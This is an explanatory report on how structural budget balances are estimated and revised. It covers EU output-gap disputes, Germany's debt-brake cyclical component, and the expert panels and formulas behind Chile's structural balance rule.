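There is much less evidence that estimates were too pessimistic after 2008. Of the five countries that made the deepest budget cuts of the period (Greece, Spain, Ireland, Italy and Portugal), only Greece and Spain later had their structural balances for 2009–2013 revised up. The revisions were about one percentage point of GDP, compared with estimated structural deficits in 2009 of 14.6% of GDP in Greece and 8.7% in Spain. On this evidence, the first estimates did not greatly exaggerate how weak public finances were.

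The economist Antonio Fatás disputes this reading, arguing that the budget cuts may have done lasting damage to output. If so, the cuts would have lowered later estimates of potential output, which would then seem to confirm the pessimistic first estimates that had justified the cuts. Burriel and colleagues reply that, ten years on, the damage would have to be very strong and persistent to explain the result. Comparing vintages cannot settle the dispute, because the later vintage reflects any damage the cuts did.

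### Different estimates for the same year

Estimates for a single year also differ between institutions. *Uncertainty over output gap and structural-balance estimates remains elevated* (Zsolt Darvas, Bruegel, 2019) compares four estimates for Italy in 2018. The Commission put the output gap at −0.1%, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) at −0.9%, and the OECD and the Italian government at about −1.5%. The estimated structural deficit was 2.2% of GDP for the Commission, 1.7% for the IMF and 1.4% for the other two. Italy's target was a balanced structural budget, so it missed the target on every estimate, but the estimates of how far it missed differed by up to 0.8 percentage points of GDP.

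Italy was not unusual. Across the 18 countries for which the Commission, the IMF and the OECD all published figures, a country's highest and lowest estimates typically differed by about 1.7 points for the output gap and 1 point for the structural balance. Darvas adds that each estimate has a large error of its own, so the true uncertainty is greater than these differences.

In *Real-Time Measures of the Output Gap and Fiscal Policy Stance*, Virkola argued that disagreement between the Commission and the IMF gives a lower bound for how far estimates would diverge once national governments published their own. Virkola also found that the two institutions' estimates for a given year tended to agree in hindsight but differed significantly in real time, when governments needed the figures.

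Duarte and colleagues found that five estimates of Portugal's structural balance still disagreed in hindsight, with a spread of about 1.2 points of GDP up to 2007–2008 and almost 2 points in 2013–2014. One of the two central bank models put output in 2007–2008 slightly below potential, while the other four estimates put it above. They also compared the estimates with an illustrative target, a structural surplus of 0.25% of GDP. Portugal had reached the target by 2017 on the OECD's figures and by 2019 on the IMF's. On the other three, it was still between 0.6 and 1.6 points short in 2019.

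### What the pandemic did to the estimates

The newest estimates in these studies are from autumn 2020, so none of the studies tests the estimates made for 2020–2022 against those of 2025 or 2026. They do show how the pandemic's arrival changed the estimates for earlier years. For Portugal, Duarte and colleagues compared the Commission's figures of autumn 2019 and autumn 2020. Between the two, the Commission substantially raised the output gaps for the years before 2018 and cut estimated potential growth for 2018 by as much as 0.7 points. The structural balances for those years fell as a result.

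Duarte and colleagues suggest that the method spread part of the 2020 collapse back over the good years before it. If they are right, the recovery that followed should have reversed part of the change once it entered the data. This also affects the Bank of Spain's results, which use the autumn 2020 figures as the final ones. The estimates for 2014 and 2015 may have looked too optimistic partly because they were compared with figures produced during the pandemic. The effect on 2003–2007 should be much smaller, because those years are far from the end of the series.

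Estimates for the pandemic years are likely to remain uncertain for some time. Even with data up to 2024, Barigozzi and colleagues' euro-area estimates for 2021 and 2022 depended on how they smoothed the trend.

### Revisions compared with the half-point step

Under the EU rules of the time, a country that had not reached its medium-term objective normally had to improve its structural balance by 0.5% of GDP a year, with more required in good times and less in bad times. The average revisions were often at least as large as this 0.5% requirement.

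| Study | Countries and years | Estimates compared | Average revision to the structural balance (points of GDP) | Number of half-point steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruegel | EU countries, up to 2018 | Consecutive spring estimates | 0.5, ignoring sign | 1.0 |
| Burriel and colleagues | 14 EU countries and the UK, 2003–2015 | Following spring and autumn 2020 | −0.55 | 1.1 |
| The same, boom years only | 2003–2007 | The same | −1.29 | 2.6 |
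| The same, crisis and recovery | 2008–2015 | The same | −0.09 | 0.2 |
| Duarte and colleagues | Portugal, 2010–2018 | Following autumn and autumn 2020 | 0.51, ignoring sign | 1.0 |
| Kuusi | Finland, three peaks | Reconstructed real-time and hindsight estimates | about −1.3 | 2.6 |

The table mixes different kinds of average. Where positive and negative revisions cancel, the average can be close to zero even if individual revisions are large, as it is for 2008–2015. The figures for Portugal and Finland leave out corrections to the budget balance, because Duarte and colleagues and Kuusi held the balance fixed.

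Darvas measured how much an estimate changes in a single year, for example by comparing the Commission's spring 2015 estimate of the 2014 structural balance with its spring 2016 estimate. The typical change was about 0.5% of GDP, and it stayed that large during the gradual recovery after the euro crisis, when there were fewer economic surprises than in 2008. He called it "unacceptable" for the EU to rely so strongly on an indicator whose typical revision is as large as the required policy action.

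The yearly step depends on the change in the structural balance, and estimates of the change are more stable than estimates of the level. If the Commission lowers its estimates for two neighbouring years by the same amount, the change between them stays the same. In the Portuguese data, the first estimate of the change differed from the autumn 2020 figure by 0.22 points on average, less than half the difference for the level. The largest revision was 0.51 points, for 2012. Estimates of the level came within 0.2 points of the autumn 2020 figure, on average, only when they were made more than six years after the year in question.

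An average error of 0.22 points is still large compared with the margins in the rules. The EU treated a shortfall from the required improvement as significant if it exceeded 0.5 points in one year or averaged more than 0.25 points over two years. The Commission's earlier figures put Portugal's improvement in 2018 above 0.5 points, but its autumn 2020 figures put it below 0.5.

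## How did the revisions weaken the European structural deficit rules?

A structural limit should make a government save in a boom and leave it room to borrow in a slump. This works only if estimated potential output does not rise and fall with actual output. In the EU, the estimates tended to rise in booms and fall in slumps, so governments seemed to have more room to borrow in a boom than they did, and seemed to need larger cuts than necessary in a slump. Governments that disliked a finding could challenge the calculation instead of changing the budget. The Commission tried to compensate for unreliable estimates with tolerances, extra indicators and discretion, and its verdicts became harder to predict.

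### Booms that looked like normal times

Latvia's economy was overheating in 2007. Wages were growing by more than 30% a year, the current account deficit had reached 21% of GDP, and unemployment had fallen to 6.1%. Yet the Commission put the NAWRU, the unemployment rate at which wage growth stays steady, almost exactly at the actual rate, which implied that the labour market was in balance. It expected the NAWRU to fall to 3.7% by 2011, as Zsolt Darvas shows in Bruegel's *Why structural balances should be scrapped from EU fiscal rules*. By 2010 unemployment was 19.5%, and the Commission projected that the NAWRU would rise to 22.2% by 2014.

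If the Commission had put the 2007 rate at 10%, trend labour would have been about 4.2% lower and potential output about 2.7% lower. At the average EU semi-elasticity of 0.5, the estimated structural balance would have been about 1.4 points of GDP worse. That is almost three years of the half-point annual improvement that the rules normally required.

The first estimate of Spain's 2007 structural balance was a surplus of about 2.4% of GDP, so the Commission had no reason to ask for savings. The later estimate was a surplus of about 0.3%. A better first estimate would have shown that Spain had almost no margin when the boom ended, but it would not have forced Spain to save more, because even a 0.3% surplus would have met a target of structural balance.

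### What governments thought they were doing

Economists have used old budget plans to find out whether governments meant to spend more in booms or did so by mistake. *Fiscal Policy in Real Time* (Cimadomo, 2012) compared the plans of OECD countries with the information governments had when they made them. It found that governments had often planned countercyclical budgets, especially in expansions, whereas studies that use revised data tend to find procyclical policy.

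Pina (2009), in *Elusive Counter-Cyclicality and Deliberate Opportunism*, used the Commission's autumn forecasts for 1987–2006 to follow budgets in 15 EU countries from plan to final outcome. He looked at each budget at four stages: the forecast made the year before, the current year's estimate, the provisional figures a year later, and the autumn 2007 data. At each stage he estimated how the cyclically adjusted balance, excluding interest, responded to the output gap as it appeared then. The plans were strongly countercyclical, but in the final data policy hardly responded to the cycle.

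The change came entirely from spending. Suppose a government spends 45 when economists put potential output at 100. If they later lower potential output to 98, the same spending becomes 45.9% of potential, and the year now looks like a boom with high government spending. Cyclically adjusted revenue does not rise in this way because revenue moves roughly in step with output, so the adjustment offsets the revision. In Pina's final data, revenue was still countercyclical, but spending had become procyclical in good times.

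Pina also tested whether governments had abandoned their plans. Departures from plans mostly did not follow the economic cycle, so he attributes the change mainly to reassessments of the economy, especially of potential output. But governments did relax their budgets around elections, which better estimates would not prevent. The relaxation averaged about 0.5 points of GDP when the election came early.

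Pina's study is limited as evidence about structural rules. Most of the years he studied came before the 2005 reform, and he calculated the output gaps himself with a statistical filter. His final figures also predate the financial crisis, after which the Commission cut its estimates for the boom years, so he may have understated the effect.

Schmidt and Sigwalt (2024) found otherwise in *Fiscal policy orientation in the euro area in real-time*, which covers 11 euro area countries from 1999 to 2019. They found that the plans themselves were procyclical, mainly when governments were tightening and outside the crisis years, and that outcomes were closer to neutral. Their period overlaps with Pina's only in 1999–2006, so a change in governments' behaviour may explain the difference. If their result holds, wrong estimates explain only part of the problem in the euro area, because governments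 planned procyclical budgets even according to the estimates they had at the time.

### Slumps that raised the structural deficit

Before estimating potential output, the Commission extends its data with two years of forecasts and three more years of projections. Darvas explains that this makes the estimates follow the cycle, because forecasters do not foresee recessions. When a recession begins, they lower the whole extended series, and estimated potential output falls with it.

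Antonio Fatás measured this effect for 2010–2014. When GDP came in 1% lower than expected, estimates of potential output fell by 0.65% to 0.85% within a year. At that rate, an unexpected 4% fall in output lowers estimated potential output by 2.6% to 3.4% and leaves a measured gap of only −0.6% to −1.4%. With a semi-elasticity of 0.5, the fall adds about 2 points of GDP to the deficit, but only 0.3 to 0.7 points count as cyclical. The remaining 1.3 to 1.7 points count as structural, and at the normal pace the government would need about three years of cuts to remove them.

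Those were unusual years. Over 1980–2017, Yvan Guillemette and Thomas Chalaux of the OECD found that a one-point change in GDP growth was associated with a 0.18-point change in the Commission's estimate of potential growth. They measured all changes in growth, not just surprises, so their figure is not directly comparable with Fatás's. According to Bruegel's *The campaign against 'nonsense' output gaps* (2019), the OECD's estimates were less than half as sensitive to the cycle as the Commission's.

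Spain is the clearest case. Its GDP began to fall in 2009. In 2013, the Commission estimated that Spanish potential output had kept growing until 2010 and then declined at an accelerating rate, and it expected the decline to end only in 2016. A large part of the slump therefore counted as lost capacity. The economics journalist Norbert Häring adds in *EU-Budget Rules Need Reform* that the Commission at times judged the Spanish labour market to be slightly overheated when unemployment was above 20%.

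Bertram, Temory and Hafele (*Updating the EU's fiscal rules*, 2022), in a study for the Greens in the European Parliament, trace such results to the way the Commission estimates the NAWRU. The filter gives the most recent data more weight, so high unemployment raises the estimate of normal unemployment. That lowers estimated potential output and the borrowing the rule allows.

It is harder to show that this arithmetic led to larger cuts. Fatás argues that cuts can do damage that then seems to confirm a low estimate of potential output. Darvas says this could apply to Italy from 2009–2010, but he also cites Italy's high public debt as a reason for the cuts and says the question needs more research. Spain is the better supported example, because the Commission later raised its estimates of Spain's structural balances for 2009–2013. However, Buti and his Commission colleagues report that Spain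 also received reduced requirements.

### Governments dispute the method

A structural deficit is easier for a government to contest than a deficit counted in euros, because the government can dispute the output gap. Eunews' *Italia e 7 stati membri* (2016) reported that on 18 March 2016 the finance ministers of Italy, Spain, Portugal, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Slovakia wrote to two senior commissioners, asking them to change the calculation. Officials circulated the letter to all member states four days later, under the cover note *Letter received by the Presidency of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2016).

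The ministers objected that the Commission's calculation looked two years ahead while governments' own looked four, according to ANSA's *Italy, seven others ask EC to review methods* (2016). Because of the end-point problem, two more years of forecast growth in a country coming out of a recession would raise the estimated trend for today, widen the negative gap and reduce the structural deficit. Some of the signatories had a direct interest in that result, since earlier in the year the Eurogroup, the meeting of euro area finance ministers, had listed Portugal, Spain and Lithuania among the countries with budgets at risk. The Eurogroup had also supported more technical work on the method, so the doubts were not confined to the eight signatories.

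The following year the ministers of Italy, Spain, France and Portugal asked for "significant changes" to the method, as FIRSTonline's *Sud Europa conti Ue da rivedere* reported. They wanted the estimates to reflect the long period of low inflation, weak growth and high unemployment. Agence Europe's *Output gap* (2017) reports that the Commission answered on 5 May that officials were evaluating the arguments but would use the existing method, which all member states had approved, for that spring's recommendations.

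Italy then directed its main technical criticism at the unemployment component. In *Fiscal rules and output gap estimation* (2019), Barbieri and Ricchi, two Italian Treasury officials, criticised the common method for its revisions and procyclicality. They proposed choosing the NAWRU model's settings through a grid search, which systematically tries many combinations. That year the Commission expected Italian unemployment of 10.9% but measured almost no slack, as the economist Philipp Heimberger noted in *'Output gap nonsense'*, published by the Vienna research institute wiiw.

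The dispute came while the Commission was asking Rome to explain why it had not reduced its debt, according to The Irish Times' *Salvini has economists' support in dispute over Rome's spending*. Italy had missed its 2018 target even by its own government's figures, so the choice of method affected how much correction the rules required, not whether Italy had complied.

The governments being judged also help set the method, through the Output Gap Working Group. Marco Buti, who led the Commission's economics department, and his colleagues defended the method in VoxEU's *Potential output and EU fiscal surveillance*, writing that the EU had approved a range of country-specific changes, with particular attention to countries where budget cuts might harm a fragile recovery. This is the strongest evidence that disputes affected the estimates, because officials considered whether cuts would be painful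 when they revised their estimates of how much an economy can produce, which does not depend on that.

### The campaign against "nonsense output gaps"

In 2019 Robin Brooks, chief economist of the Institute of International Finance, an association of large banks, made the argument on social media. In one post, reproduced by Econlib, he wrote that since 2007 Germany's GDP had grown by 12% and Spain's by 1%, while Italy's had fallen by 8%. Yet he said the IMF gave all three the same output gaps: +0.8% for Germany, +0.7% for Spain and −1.0% for Italy.

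His figures support only part of the claim. Spain's output gap was almost the same as Germany's, but Italy's was 1.8 points lower, which would change a structural balance by about 0.9 points of GDP. The Commission's forecasts for 2019 fit the claim better, because they put the output gaps of both Germany and Italy at about −0.25%.

Brooks and his colleague Greg Basile built their own estimates of potential output. They assumed a permanent loss of 5% in 2008 and slower growth afterwards, at half the pre-crisis rate in Portugal, a third in Spain and Italy, and a tenth in Greece. Their output gaps were much larger than the official ones. Because they chose those fractions themselves, the exercise shows how strongly the gap depends on assumptions about growth after a crisis, but not that their gaps were right.

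They also pointed out that inflation, which should rise as slack disappears, stayed low in countries where official estimates showed little or no slack. Across the euro area, the Commission's estimate of the output gap rose from −3.1% in 2013 to +0.5% in 2018, while core inflation, which excludes volatile prices such as energy, stayed at about 1%.

The historian Adam Tooze argued in Social Europe's *Output gap nonsense* that weak demand explained a significant part of Italy's slowdown. He also warned that treating Italy and Germany as if they were at the same point in the cycle would help nationalist politicians. By contrast, the economist Scott Sumner argued that Italy's gap is large if potential output means what the country could produce with much better policies, but that extra demand would not close such a gap.

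Buti and his colleagues replied that a country's output gap depends on how far output is from its own potential, not on how fast it has grown. Germany's output and potential output had both grown about three times as fast as Italy's over 20 years, so the two countries' average gaps were similar. They are right that slow growth alone does not prove slack, which weakens Brooks's comparison. But a 20-year average does not show how large the gap was in 2019. Darvas noted that the OECD put Italy's 2019 gap 2.4 points below Germany's, and the IMF put it 1.8 points below.

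They argued that supply conditions also affect inflation. In Germany, for example, unemployment had fallen without pushing up labour costs, which suggested a lower NAWRU. Darvas answered that a lower NAWRU raises potential output, so the output gap should be negative, not closed. He also rejected their argument about cheap imports, because import prices rose in 2017 and 2018 while core inflation did not change. He was more convinced by their comparison with Japan, where inflation stayed low for years despite huge central bank support. Low inflation is therefore evidence against the official estimate, but it does not establish a better one.

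The Commission's main empirical defence combined seven indicators: price inflation, wage inflation, the current account balance, GDP growth, short-term unemployment, a survey measure of slack, and firms' capacity use. Its economists extracted the movement common to all seven and found that it was highly correlated with the official output gap for Germany, Italy, Spain and Portugal from 2000 to 2018. Price inflation and the current account, on which the critics relied, were ambiguous signals of the cycle.

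This is good evidence that the official gap tracks upturns and downturns, but it is weaker evidence about the points in dispute. Two series can move together for 18 years and still be a point or two apart in any given year, and a structural limit depends on the level of the gap. The test was not fully independent, because capacity use and wages already feed into the official estimate. It also did not use the figures available at the time, so it could not show how reliable the estimates were when governments needed them. Darvas complained that Buti and his colleagues had left out the revisions and the procyclicality.

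Critics had better evidence for the claim that estimated potential output follows actual output. For 13 euro area countries, Heimberger compared the loss of potential output with the loss of real GDP, both measured against the pre-crisis trend, and found that they matched almost one for one, with a slope of 0.97. Lasting damage from the crisis could produce the same match, so it does not prove that the estimates were wrong. But together with Fatás's one-year results, the match makes it hard to treat the estimates as independent of the slump they were supposed to adjust for.

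Heimberger suggested another reason why the Commission's economists defended the model so firmly. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Output gap nonsense and the EU's fiscal rules*, he argues that the legitimacy of the EU's rules depended on the model's authority. Buti and his colleagues, however, accepted that nobody can observe potential output and wrote that the EU had never meant the estimates to lead to automatic decisions.

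### Tolerances, second indicators and judgement

When finance ministers adopted the common method in 2002, they welcomed the Commission's intention to apply it in a "non-mechanistic, transparent and consistent way", three aims that are hard to meet at once. A 2011 reform introduced the half-point tolerance for shortfalls, and officials later added more ways to depart from the estimate.

In 2016 the Commission introduced "constrained judgement". Its economists run a plausibility check, which compares the official output gap with a range suggested by other indicators of the cycle. If the official figure falls outside that range, officials may use their own judgement when they set how fast a country must improve its structural balance. Buti and his colleagues report that countries including Spain and Slovenia received lower requirements under these provisions and the country-specific changes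 to the method.

The Commission also gave more weight to the expenditure benchmark, which compares the growth of government spending, adjusted for new revenue measures, with average potential growth over ten years. The Eurogroup's *Summing up letter September 2016* (2016) records that technical talks on making the rules simpler and more predictable were focusing on wider use of the benchmark, and that specific proposals for ministers were still to come. The committees that prepare the ministers' meetings also still had work to do on "the volatility coming from output gap estimates".

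The benchmark is steadier than the structural balance, so a budget can breach one and comply with the other. Suppose the Commission lowers its estimate of potential output by 2% for one year and the years after it. The structural balance for that year worsens by about 1 point of GDP, or two years of normal adjustment. Average potential growth over ten years falls by only 0.2 points, which reduces permitted spending growth by about 0.1% of GDP in a country where the government spends half of GDP. If only one indicator shows a breach, officials have to decide which to believe.

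A government drafting its budget therefore had to guess the Commission's next estimate of potential output, whether the plausibility check would override it, and which indicator would count for more. Each addition had a good reason, since an automatic verdict based on a bad estimate would have been worse. But the European Fiscal Board, the EU's advisory body on fiscal policy, judged that the growing complexity raised questions about transparency and equal treatment. The European Court of Auditors found that the permitted deviations eroded the targets. Buti and his colleagues conceded that many people now saw the framework as too complex and that predictability conflicted with discretion.

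### Germany's cyclical component

Under Germany's debt brake, the estimated output gap directly affects how much the federal government may borrow. In a 2025 statement to the Bundestag, the economist Philippa Sigl-Glöckner explains that the finance and economics ministries estimate the gap and multiply it by 0.203 to get the cyclical component. If GDP is €20 billion below potential, the government may borrow about €4 billion more, and it must borrow about €4 billion less if GDP is €20 billion above potential.

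In 2021 Germany's incoming coalition promised to review the method without changing the constitutional rule. Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2025), a German foundation, confirms that the calculation changed in 2024. In *Die Konjunkturkomponente wurde angepasst*, a paper from the Berlin think tank Dezernat Zukunft, Rennert and Schuster (2024) estimate that the new method raised permitted federal borrowing for 2025 by about €3.4 billion.

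The ministries had always used the statistical office's middle scenario for migration, although actual migration had been higher in almost every year since the debt brake began. Now they adjust that scenario by the previous year's forecasting error, within the range of the office's low and high scenarios. They also brought the models that extend past trends in investment, labour force participation and working hours into line with the Commission's.

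| Input to potential output | What changed for 2025 | Effect on permitted borrowing (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | Trend raised from 74.9% to 75.3% | +3.2 |
| Investment rate | Trend raised | +0.5 |
| Migration | Forecast raised | +0.5 |
| Working hours | Trend lowered by almost one hour per worker a year | −0.8 |
| Total | | +3.4 |

Rennert and Schuster reached these figures by comparing the component that the government published in April 2024 with the one the old method would have produced. To estimate the latter, they used the values published in February for the inputs that the ministries had changed. They assume that new data barely moved those inputs between February and April, so that the difference reflects the method. The result is their own estimate, but the scale is plausible. The limit of 0.35% of GDP is about €15 billion, so the change added more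 than a fifth to it without a vote on the constitution.

The change also seems to have improved the estimate. The old migration assumption was usually too low, and one of the four adjustments reduced permitted borrowing. But no one could tell a genuine correction from a convenient one by looking only at the budget, because both increase permitted borrowing.

Rennert and Schuster would also count the expected effects of new policies on potential output, as Britain's budget watchdog does. They calculate that the government's 2024 growth package, which aimed to bring more people into work, could have added another €3 billion for 2025. If the ministries made that estimate themselves, the government could raise its own borrowing limit by announcing reforms and forecasting that they would succeed.

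Breuer and Truger (2026) examine another change of method, for one of the German states, that would average several past estimates of potential output for the same budget year. This would make the estimates more stable and allow larger deficits now, with matching surpluses in a later upswing. Few people in the current German debate want to abandon the structural limit. The government's reform commission ended in July 2026 with three rival proposals, but a large majority of its 15 members agreed that a structural deficit limit is a suitable tool, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Reform der Schuldenbremse*.

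### What the EU has checked since 2024

Germany still uses the EU's method for estimating the output gap to calculate its cyclical component, but the EU no longer uses the structural balance for its yearly checks. A spending path lasting four to seven years has replaced the medium-term objective (Schuster-Johnson 2025, *Eine Agenda für die Expertenkommission zur Schuldenbremse*). Each year the Commission compares a country's net expenditure with the path. Officials can observe most of that spending, so a later revision to the output gap no longer turns a past year's compliance into a breach.

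Estimates still affect the spending path when the Commission and the government agree on it. The Commission bases the path on a projection of public debt that depends on potential growth. For countries with high debt or deficits, the 2024 regulation also requires yearly improvements in the structural primary balance, which is the structural balance before interest payments. The normal improvement is 0.4% of GDP a year, or 0.25% on a seven-year path, until the structural deficit falls to 1.5% of GDP. To set the limit on spending growth, officials start from potential growth and inflation and subtract the required improvement. If they overestimate potential growth by half a percentage point in each year of a four-year path, permitted spending ends up about 2% too high, or 1% of GDP where the government spends half of GDP.

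## How do Chile's expert panels set the trend parameters?

Chile's government bases its trend figures on forecasts from economists outside the finance ministry, whereas Germany's ministries estimate the output gap themselves. For the 2027 budget, 25 economists supplied forecasts for trend GDP and 24 for the copper price. Finance ministry officials then calculated trend GDP from the forecasts, and Budget Office officials calculated the reference copper price, each using a published method.

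### From tax revenue to a spending limit

The European Commission multiplies the output gap by one semi-elasticity for the whole budget. Chile's Budget Office adjusts five kinds of revenue separately and makes no adjustment to spending. Under the July 2026 decree of the Ministerio de Hacienda, the five are non-mining taxes, health insurance contributions, copper money from the state mining company Codelco, taxes on the large private copper mines, and lithium revenue. The basic formula is:

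structural balance = actual balance − sum of the five cyclical adjustments

For each non-mining tax, the Budget Office calculates the cyclical part of the year's revenue as:

cyclical revenue = revenue − (revenue − temporary measures) × (trend GDP ÷ actual GDP)^elasticity

GDP here means non-mining GDP. Temporary measures are tax changes, such as a postponed payment, that reverse themselves, usually within the following year. The elasticity is the percentage by which a tax's revenue changes when GDP changes by 1%. In a 2022 text of the decree, the Ministerio de Hacienda set the elasticity at 1.04 for VAT and other indirect taxes, 1.63 for taxes paid with the annual return and 2.39 for monthly advance payments of income tax. If trend GDP is 1% above actual GDP, the Budget Office counts structural VAT revenue as 1.0% higher than actual revenue, and structural advance payments as 2.4% higher.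 For taxes paid with the annual return, it uses the previous year's GDP gap, because people pay them on the previous year's income.

The copper adjustment removes the revenue that comes from an unusually high price, or adds what an unusually low price has cost. Under the 2022 text, the Budget Office calculated it for Codelco from the amount of copper sold:

cyclical copper revenue = pounds of copper sold × (actual price − reference price) × exchange rate

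The taxes on ten large private mines had their own, longer formulas. The 2026 decree replaced this approach with the percentage difference between the actual and the reference price, applied to the copper revenue that the government receives. If revenue moves in proportion to the price, this amounts to:

cyclical copper revenue = copper revenue × (actual price − reference price) ÷ actual price

For lithium, the Budget Office averages the revenue of earlier years and treats anything above that average as cyclical. No panel is involved.

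Structural revenue is actual revenue minus the five adjustments. The government sets a target for the structural balance, and the spending limit follows:

permitted spending = structural revenue − target balance

If structural revenue is 22% of GDP and the target is a deficit of 2.6%, the government may spend 24.6% of GDP. If officials overestimate structural revenue by half a percentage point of GDP, the government can spend half a point too much and still appear to meet its target.

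The Budget Office publishes each year's structural balance at least seven times, beginning with the budget bill in the previous year. It updates its forecasts of revenue and GDP each time but keeps the trend figures from the original budget. In the EU, a new estimate of potential output could change the verdict on a past budget, but in Chile this can happen only when the central bank revises the GDP data that the panel used. Officials then have to recalculate the trend with the panel's old forecasts, without consulting the panel again. Otherwise, a revision that raised GDP by 2% in every year would look like a boom.

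### The legal basis

Officials have consulted the panels since 2002, a year after Chile's voluntary rule began. The fiscal responsibility law of 2006 gave the calculation a legal basis by requiring the Budget Office to estimate the structural balance every year, as the Autonomous Fiscal Council explains in *Metodología vigente de los parámetros estructurales*. The law leaves the method to a finance ministry decree, which must also state how officials will collect the opinions of independent experts. The ministry can therefore change the method without a vote in Congress.

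| Year | Legal instrument | Main effect on the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Law 20,128 | Required an annual calculation and the consultation of independent experts |
| 2019 | Law 21,148 | Created the Autonomous Fiscal Council (CFA) |
| 2019 | Decree 145 | Put the method into a decree; before that, the Budget Office published it each year |
| 2022 | Decree 218 | Replaced trend GDP with non-mining trend GDP |
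| 2023 | Decree 346 | Replaced Decree 218 and set the current approach to non-mining trend GDP |
| 2024 | Decree 275 | Defined a separate trend for the whole economy, for use outside the rule |
| 2026 | Decree 203 | Replaced Decree 346, changed the copper adjustment and added lithium |

Under Decree 145, panel members forecast the growth of investment, the labour force and productivity. The ministry put each member's forecasts into a production function to get one trend estimate per member, then dropped the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest. The manual with the detailed equations was not public, but the ministry showed the equations to the panel.

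*Metodología para el cálculo del PIB No Minero Tendencial* (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2024) gives three reasons why the ministry later removed mining from the calculation. Mining output is volatile, and its temporary changes are hard to tell from its lasting ones. Taxes on the rest of the economy depend on non-mining activity. And the usual production function assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, which does not hold for mines whose ore is getting poorer.

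### How the ministry turns forecasts into trend GDP

For the budget year, panel members forecast quantities that statisticians will later measure, rather than submitting an estimate of trend GDP. In the 2024 round, each member forecast non-mining GDP and unemployment for every quarter to the end of the budget year. They also forecast overall inflation, and inflation excluding the most volatile prices, for a year longer. Ministry officials dropped the highest and lowest forecasts for each quarter and averaged the rest. They added these averages to the historical data, which began in 2001, and ran the combined data through a multivariate filter, a model that infers the trend from several series at once.

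The Hodrick-Prescott filter looks only at GDP. Chile's filter also uses inflation and unemployment to judge whether the economy is above or below its trend. Its design follows a 2015 working paper from the International Monetary Fund. In a slightly shortened form, with GDP in logarithms, its main equations are:

- output gap: yₜ = Yₜ − Ȳₜ
- trend GDP: Ȳₜ = Ȳₜ₋₁ + Gₜ + shock
- trend growth: Gₜ = θ × G* + (1 − θ) × Gₜ₋₁ + shock
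- persistence of the gap: yₜ = φ × yₜ₋₁ + shock
- inflation: πₜ = λ × expected inflationₜ + (1 − λ) × πₜ₋₁ + β × yₜ + shock
- unemployment: uₜ = τ₂ × uₜ₋₁ + τ₁ × yₜ + shock

Y is actual GDP, Ȳ is trend GDP, and u is the long-run unemployment rate minus the actual rate. The long-run rate is an estimate that can drift over time. The Greek letters are fixed weights. The shocks are the movements that the equations do not explain, and the estimated path of trend GDP is the one that makes them most plausible.

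Suppose GDP jumps by 2%. If inflation rises and unemployment falls at the same time, the model attributes much of the jump to the output gap. If both barely move, it attributes more of the jump to the trend, which raises structural revenue and permitted spending.

The ministry, not the panel, chooses the values to which the model returns in the long run. In 2024 these were trend growth of about 1.9% a year, taken from the central bank, and unemployment of 7.7%, the average for 2014–2023. Both gaps close in the long run, and inflation returns to the central bank's target.

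The panel's forecasts matter because a filter is most sensitive to the data at the end of a series, which is known as the end-point problem. The rule needs trend GDP for the budget year, which has not begun when officials run the filter. In the 2024 round, the panel forecast at least the last six quarters of the series. Overly optimistic growth forecasts raise estimated trend GDP, unless the panel's forecasts of inflation and unemployment also point to an overheated economy.

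For the four years after the budget year, members do submit trend growth directly. They have to justify it with a production function, normally in this form:

trend growth = productivity growth ÷ (1 − β) + growth of the labour force + growth of hours worked + growth of labour quality

Here β is the weight of capital in production, not the β in the inflation equation. The ministry supplies β and the growth rate of labour quality, which was 0.44% a year in 2024. If β is 0.5, a panel member who expects productivity to grow by 0.4%, the labour force to grow by 0.8% and hours to fall by 0.2% would estimate trend growth at about 1.8%. Officials again drop the highest and lowest figures for each year and average the rest.

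Because the two techniques differ, the estimate for a given year can change when that year becomes the budget year. The economist Juan Ortiz, quoted in La Tercera's *Presupuesto 2027* (2026), said the 2025 panel had projected trend growth of 2% for 2027. He expected the 2026 round to give 2.1%. The official result, published in September, was 2.6%. New data may explain part of the increase, but the method also changed, from the members' own projections of trend growth to the filter. With the 2022 elasticities, an extra 0.6 points of trend growth raises structural VAT revenue by about 0.6% and structural advance payments by about 1.4%.

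### Who chooses the members, and what the CFA can do

Economists who want to join a panel enter one of two public registers. The 2022 text required a degree in economics, engineering, finance or a related field, and seven years of relevant experience, or four years with a master's degree and one year with a doctorate. It excluded members of Congress, ministers and most government employees, but allowed staff of state universities and the central bank.

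The finance ministry makes the final choice of panel members. Under the 2024 procedure, it asked the CFA each year for a list of candidates, which it used to bring each panel up to at least 20 members. If fewer than 15 sent forecasts, it had to consult the panel a second time. Members are unpaid and speak for themselves, not their employers. Under the 2022 text, they could serve no more than six consecutive years unless there were too few other candidates. After asking the CFA for its opinion, the minister could also replace a member whose forecasts had repeatedly been far wrong.

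By law the CFA observes the consultation, reviews the calculations, publishes its opinion and proposes names for vacant panel seats. It can also recommend changes to the method. It does not appoint panel members, choose the method or set the figures. Under the 2026 decree, the Budget Office must send it the full spreadsheets at least five working days before each publication of the structural balance. The CFA has until the day before publication to state whether officials applied the method correctly.

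The Consejo Fiscal Autónomo (CFA)'s *Análisis y recomendaciones sobre el funcionamiento de los Comités Consultivos* (2021) describes a dispute that year over the limits of the council's role. The panels held their opening sessions on 6 August. Three days later, the ministry published a decree that changed the method and made the CFA responsible for appointing members. The CFA objected that the law allowed it only to observe and nominate. The ministry withdrew the changes, but it published the decree restoring the old method on 14 September, a day after the panels' results, and applied it retroactively. The CFA confirmed that the results complied with the restored rules. It also reported that the ministry had not asked it for nominations that year and had sent it the registers only one working day before choosing the members.

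The ministry followed some of the CFA's later advice. When the 2025 round opened, the budget director announced that the state copper commission would no longer answer the copper panel's questions, to avoid influencing the forecasts (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2025). The finance minister, Mario Marcel, told the GDP panel that the ministry set the method, while the members supplied the variables that left more room for discretion.

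### The round for the 2027 budget

The 2026 round took just over nine weeks from the close of registration to the publication of the results. The dates below come from the planned timetable reported by La Tercera and the copper panel's official record, *Acta Resultados del Comité Consultivo del Precio de Referencia del Cobre 2026* (2026), from Dipres, the Budget Office.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
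| 30 June | Registration closes |
| 13 July | Planned date for the ministry and the Budget Office to announce the members |
| 23 July | The copper panel holds its opening session, planned for 20 July, with the CFA as observer |
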